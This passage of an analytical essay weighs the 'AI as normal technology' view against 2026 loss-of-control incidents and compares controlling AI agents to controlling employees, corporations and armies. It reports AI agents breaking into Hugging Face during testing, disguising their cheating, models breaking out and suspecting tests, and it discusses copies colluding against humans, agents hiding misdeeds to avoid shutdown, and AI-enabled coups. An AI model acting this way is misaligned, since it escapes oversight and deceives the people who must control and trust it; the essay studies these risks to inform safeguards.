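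*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) supports the historical half of their case. Makrehchi reviews seven upheavals, from writing to the internet, and finds that societies absorbed all of them into new institutions. But one of the seven, the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages, killed most of the people of the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states did not absorb it. Survivors write the histories, so people will always appear to have survived. Makrehchi does allow that AI's worst outcomes could be unprecedented.

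In 2026 the blogger oliviahelens replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that we can learn about institutions from slow adoption, but very little about AI. A change can take decades and still be unlike any before it. Companies racing to build the most capable model also have a reason to tolerate errors, which weakens the market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor count on, and a single severe error could be catastrophic.

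Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI won't be more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI. Garry Kasparov said something similar about chess after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and for years teams of a human and a computer did beat computers alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that by about 2013 the human added nothing to these teams. A person who always does what the machine suggests isn't meaningfully controlling it.

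The reply is less convincing on two predictions it describes as already failing. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, which is still in the future. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 won most of its debates against people, but changing your mind in a debate doesn't go against your interests. Their broader expectation, that there are few mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, has held up worse, because AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for years.

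Adoption has also been quick in at least one field. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

### What the events of 2026 changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis as the claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this view because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, so slow adoption did not protect anyone.

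A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. These concessions are substantial, since their original argument depends mainly on organisations taking basic precautions.

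Kapoor and Narayanan still think the year's events support their main point, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They therefore want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they would spend extra money on controlling agents before improving the agents' aims.

The incidents strengthen the claim that AI can pursue aims nobody chose, since no one at OpenAI wanted agents to spend days making their cheating look acceptable. But the aims were small, mostly to do well on the task at hand, and no published case involves an agent that worked towards a goal of its own for months.

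These incidents do little to settle whether there will be a second attempt, because both sides predicted roughly what happened. Everybody survived and the developers learned something, as Barak expected, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect survivable failures from AI that is too weak to take over. A more informative test would be whether a repair that works on one generation of models still works on the next without anyone redoing it. The evidence so far is mixed. Break-outs by Anthropic's Mythos models became much rarer, but the improved model's output also expressed more suspicion that it was being tested, which is the condition that Bob was in.

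The year's events weakened the idea that people learn from every accident they survive, because they first have to notice the accident. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only after the victim had announced it. This late detection was a human failure, and it makes failures inherent to AI systems more dangerous.

Both camps now share some worries. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan said that the normal-technology view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. In a later note, he wrote that people keep control because some steps still need a human, and that a fully closed loop, with no step that needs a human, could end that control. He thinks that loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

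It isn't clear how close AI is to building its own successors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to do this with no human help. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Ball, who opposes many restrictions on AI, would still support laws against letting AI develop its successors without practical human control.

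### Human and inherent failures, point by point

Even if nothing catastrophic happens, the two kinds of failure respond to different treatment.

| | Stewardship failure | Inherent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can punishment or liability deter it? | Often, if people expect to be caught | Not in the system itself, though liability can make a developer search for a fix or wait |
| Can training or culture correct it? | Yes, but each new employee has to learn the lesson | Sometimes, and in every copy at once, but the fix may work only in familiar situations |
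| Does one fault repeat in every copy? | Seldom, because people differ, unless they all follow the same bad rule | Usually, since the copies have the same weights |
| Can investigators question or inspect the source? | They can question people, who may lie | They can read records and rerun the model, but can't fully read its weights or trust its explanations |
| How fast does it spread? | Usually over weeks or years | In minutes if the copies are already running |

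Liability affects an AI developer much as it affects any other company. If a careless release earns $100 million and courts hold the developer liable for one such release in four, damages must exceed $400 million per case to make carelessness unprofitable. Damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because it can't pay more than it has.

Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake, which matters when someone is trying to exploit it. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, each with a 1% chance of paying a forged invoice. If all of them receive the same forgery, it fools about ten, and the other 990 can raise the alarm. If 1,000 copies of one model do the job instead, 99 forgeries in 100 might fool none of them and the other one fool them all. The company loses the same amount on average, but a criminal who finds the forgery that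 works can use it everywhere. Real copies are less uniform than this because chance affects what a model writes. Some of the July agents, for example, refused to join the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument against keeping AI in a few hands. If many products use one model, they all share its weaknesses, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. In January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked a Microsoft database program and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. The flaw was in every copy, but the worm did so much damage because thousands of people had not installed the fix Microsoft had published six months earlier.

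Human failures are worse than AI failures in several respects. An investigator can't return a dishonest manager to an earlier moment and change one fact, as Anthropic did with its models. People can also hide evidence for years, hire lawyers and vote for politicians who suit them. They also forget what they have learned. Drug makers have known that diethylene glycol is poisonous since 1937, yet children were still dying of it in 2025. A developer that corrects a model it hosts corrects every copy the same day, though the fault can return when it trains the next model. The worst harm by far has come from people who intended it, and nothing a machine has done by accident compares with the two world wars.

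### Employees, corporations and armies

Aircraft and medicines have no aims. If AI agents do, it may be better to look at how people have controlled other agents they gave power to. Satya Nadella of Microsoft suggested something like this in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, and to make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task.

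Businesses have a lot of experience with dishonest insiders. In 1995 Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. He was able to hide his losses for more than two years because he also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. Banks normally give those jobs to different people, so that a thief needs an accomplice. This is a good rule for AI agents too, because it doesn't require knowing who is honest, and an AI agent's honesty is hard to establish.

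The rule applies to AI only if the two agents are really separate. A company that has one copy of a model check another is in effect letting the model check its own work, much as Leeson kept his own books. It would be safer to use a different model, or a person, for the more important checks.

Other methods of controlling employees work less well on AI agents. Most employees don't steal, partly because they would lose their salary, their reputation and perhaps their freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose. A developer can threaten to retrain it or switch it off, but if the threat has any effect, it may just give the agent a reason to hide what it did. References are also less useful. A bank may watch someone for 20 years before making them a director, while the models in an agent change every few months. Even a long record can be misleading. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow,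 on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001.

A corporation is closer to an AI system in one way, since it can pursue an aim that none of its staff would have chosen alone. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants, and by the early 1800s it ruled much of India and had about 260,000 soldiers. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773 but took away its power to govern only in 1858, after a large rebellion. So a state can recover power from an agent that has outgrown its purpose, but in this case it took 85 years, during which the company had friends and shareholders in Parliament.

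Parliament could wait because the company could act only as fast as its ships sailed. The company also consisted of people, so its clerks could reveal what it was doing, its officers could resign, and Parliament could put its officials on trial. Companies today also consist of people, and much of corporate law depends on that. If AI agents did most of a company's work, it would still have directors to sue, but far fewer people inside it who might object.

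Armies are the most worrying precedent, because an army has the means to replace the people it serves. Rulers in Egypt tried to prevent this by buying boys from distant countries, the Mamluks, and training them as soldiers with no local family and no loyalty except to their master. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on them heavily. He died in 1249, and the next year his Mamluks murdered his son and heir and took the throne. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517. The Mamluks' loyalty to the man who raised them had not extended to his dynasty. AI developers are similarly uncertain about what exactly their training has taught an AI system.

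Many modern rulers have one armed force watch another. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this makes coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new rival force can provoke one. Some people propose that several superintelligent systems could similarly keep each other in check. Yudkowsky answers that such systems could make an agreement that excludes humans. Soldiers from rival forces have sometimes conspired together too, but this is difficult because a plotter who approaches the wrong officer may be shot. Coordination might be easier for copies of one model, since each can reasonably predict that the others will decide as it does.

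A coup that needs thousands of soldiers gives thousands of people a chance to refuse, and this has protected many governments. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but commanders of the units ordered to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. With an army of AI agents, one round of training could determine whether all of them obey. If developers trained the agents to refuse illegal orders, they might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. But if developers trained them to obey whoever owned them, the owner could attempt a coup without persuading anyone, and the agents would be working as designed.
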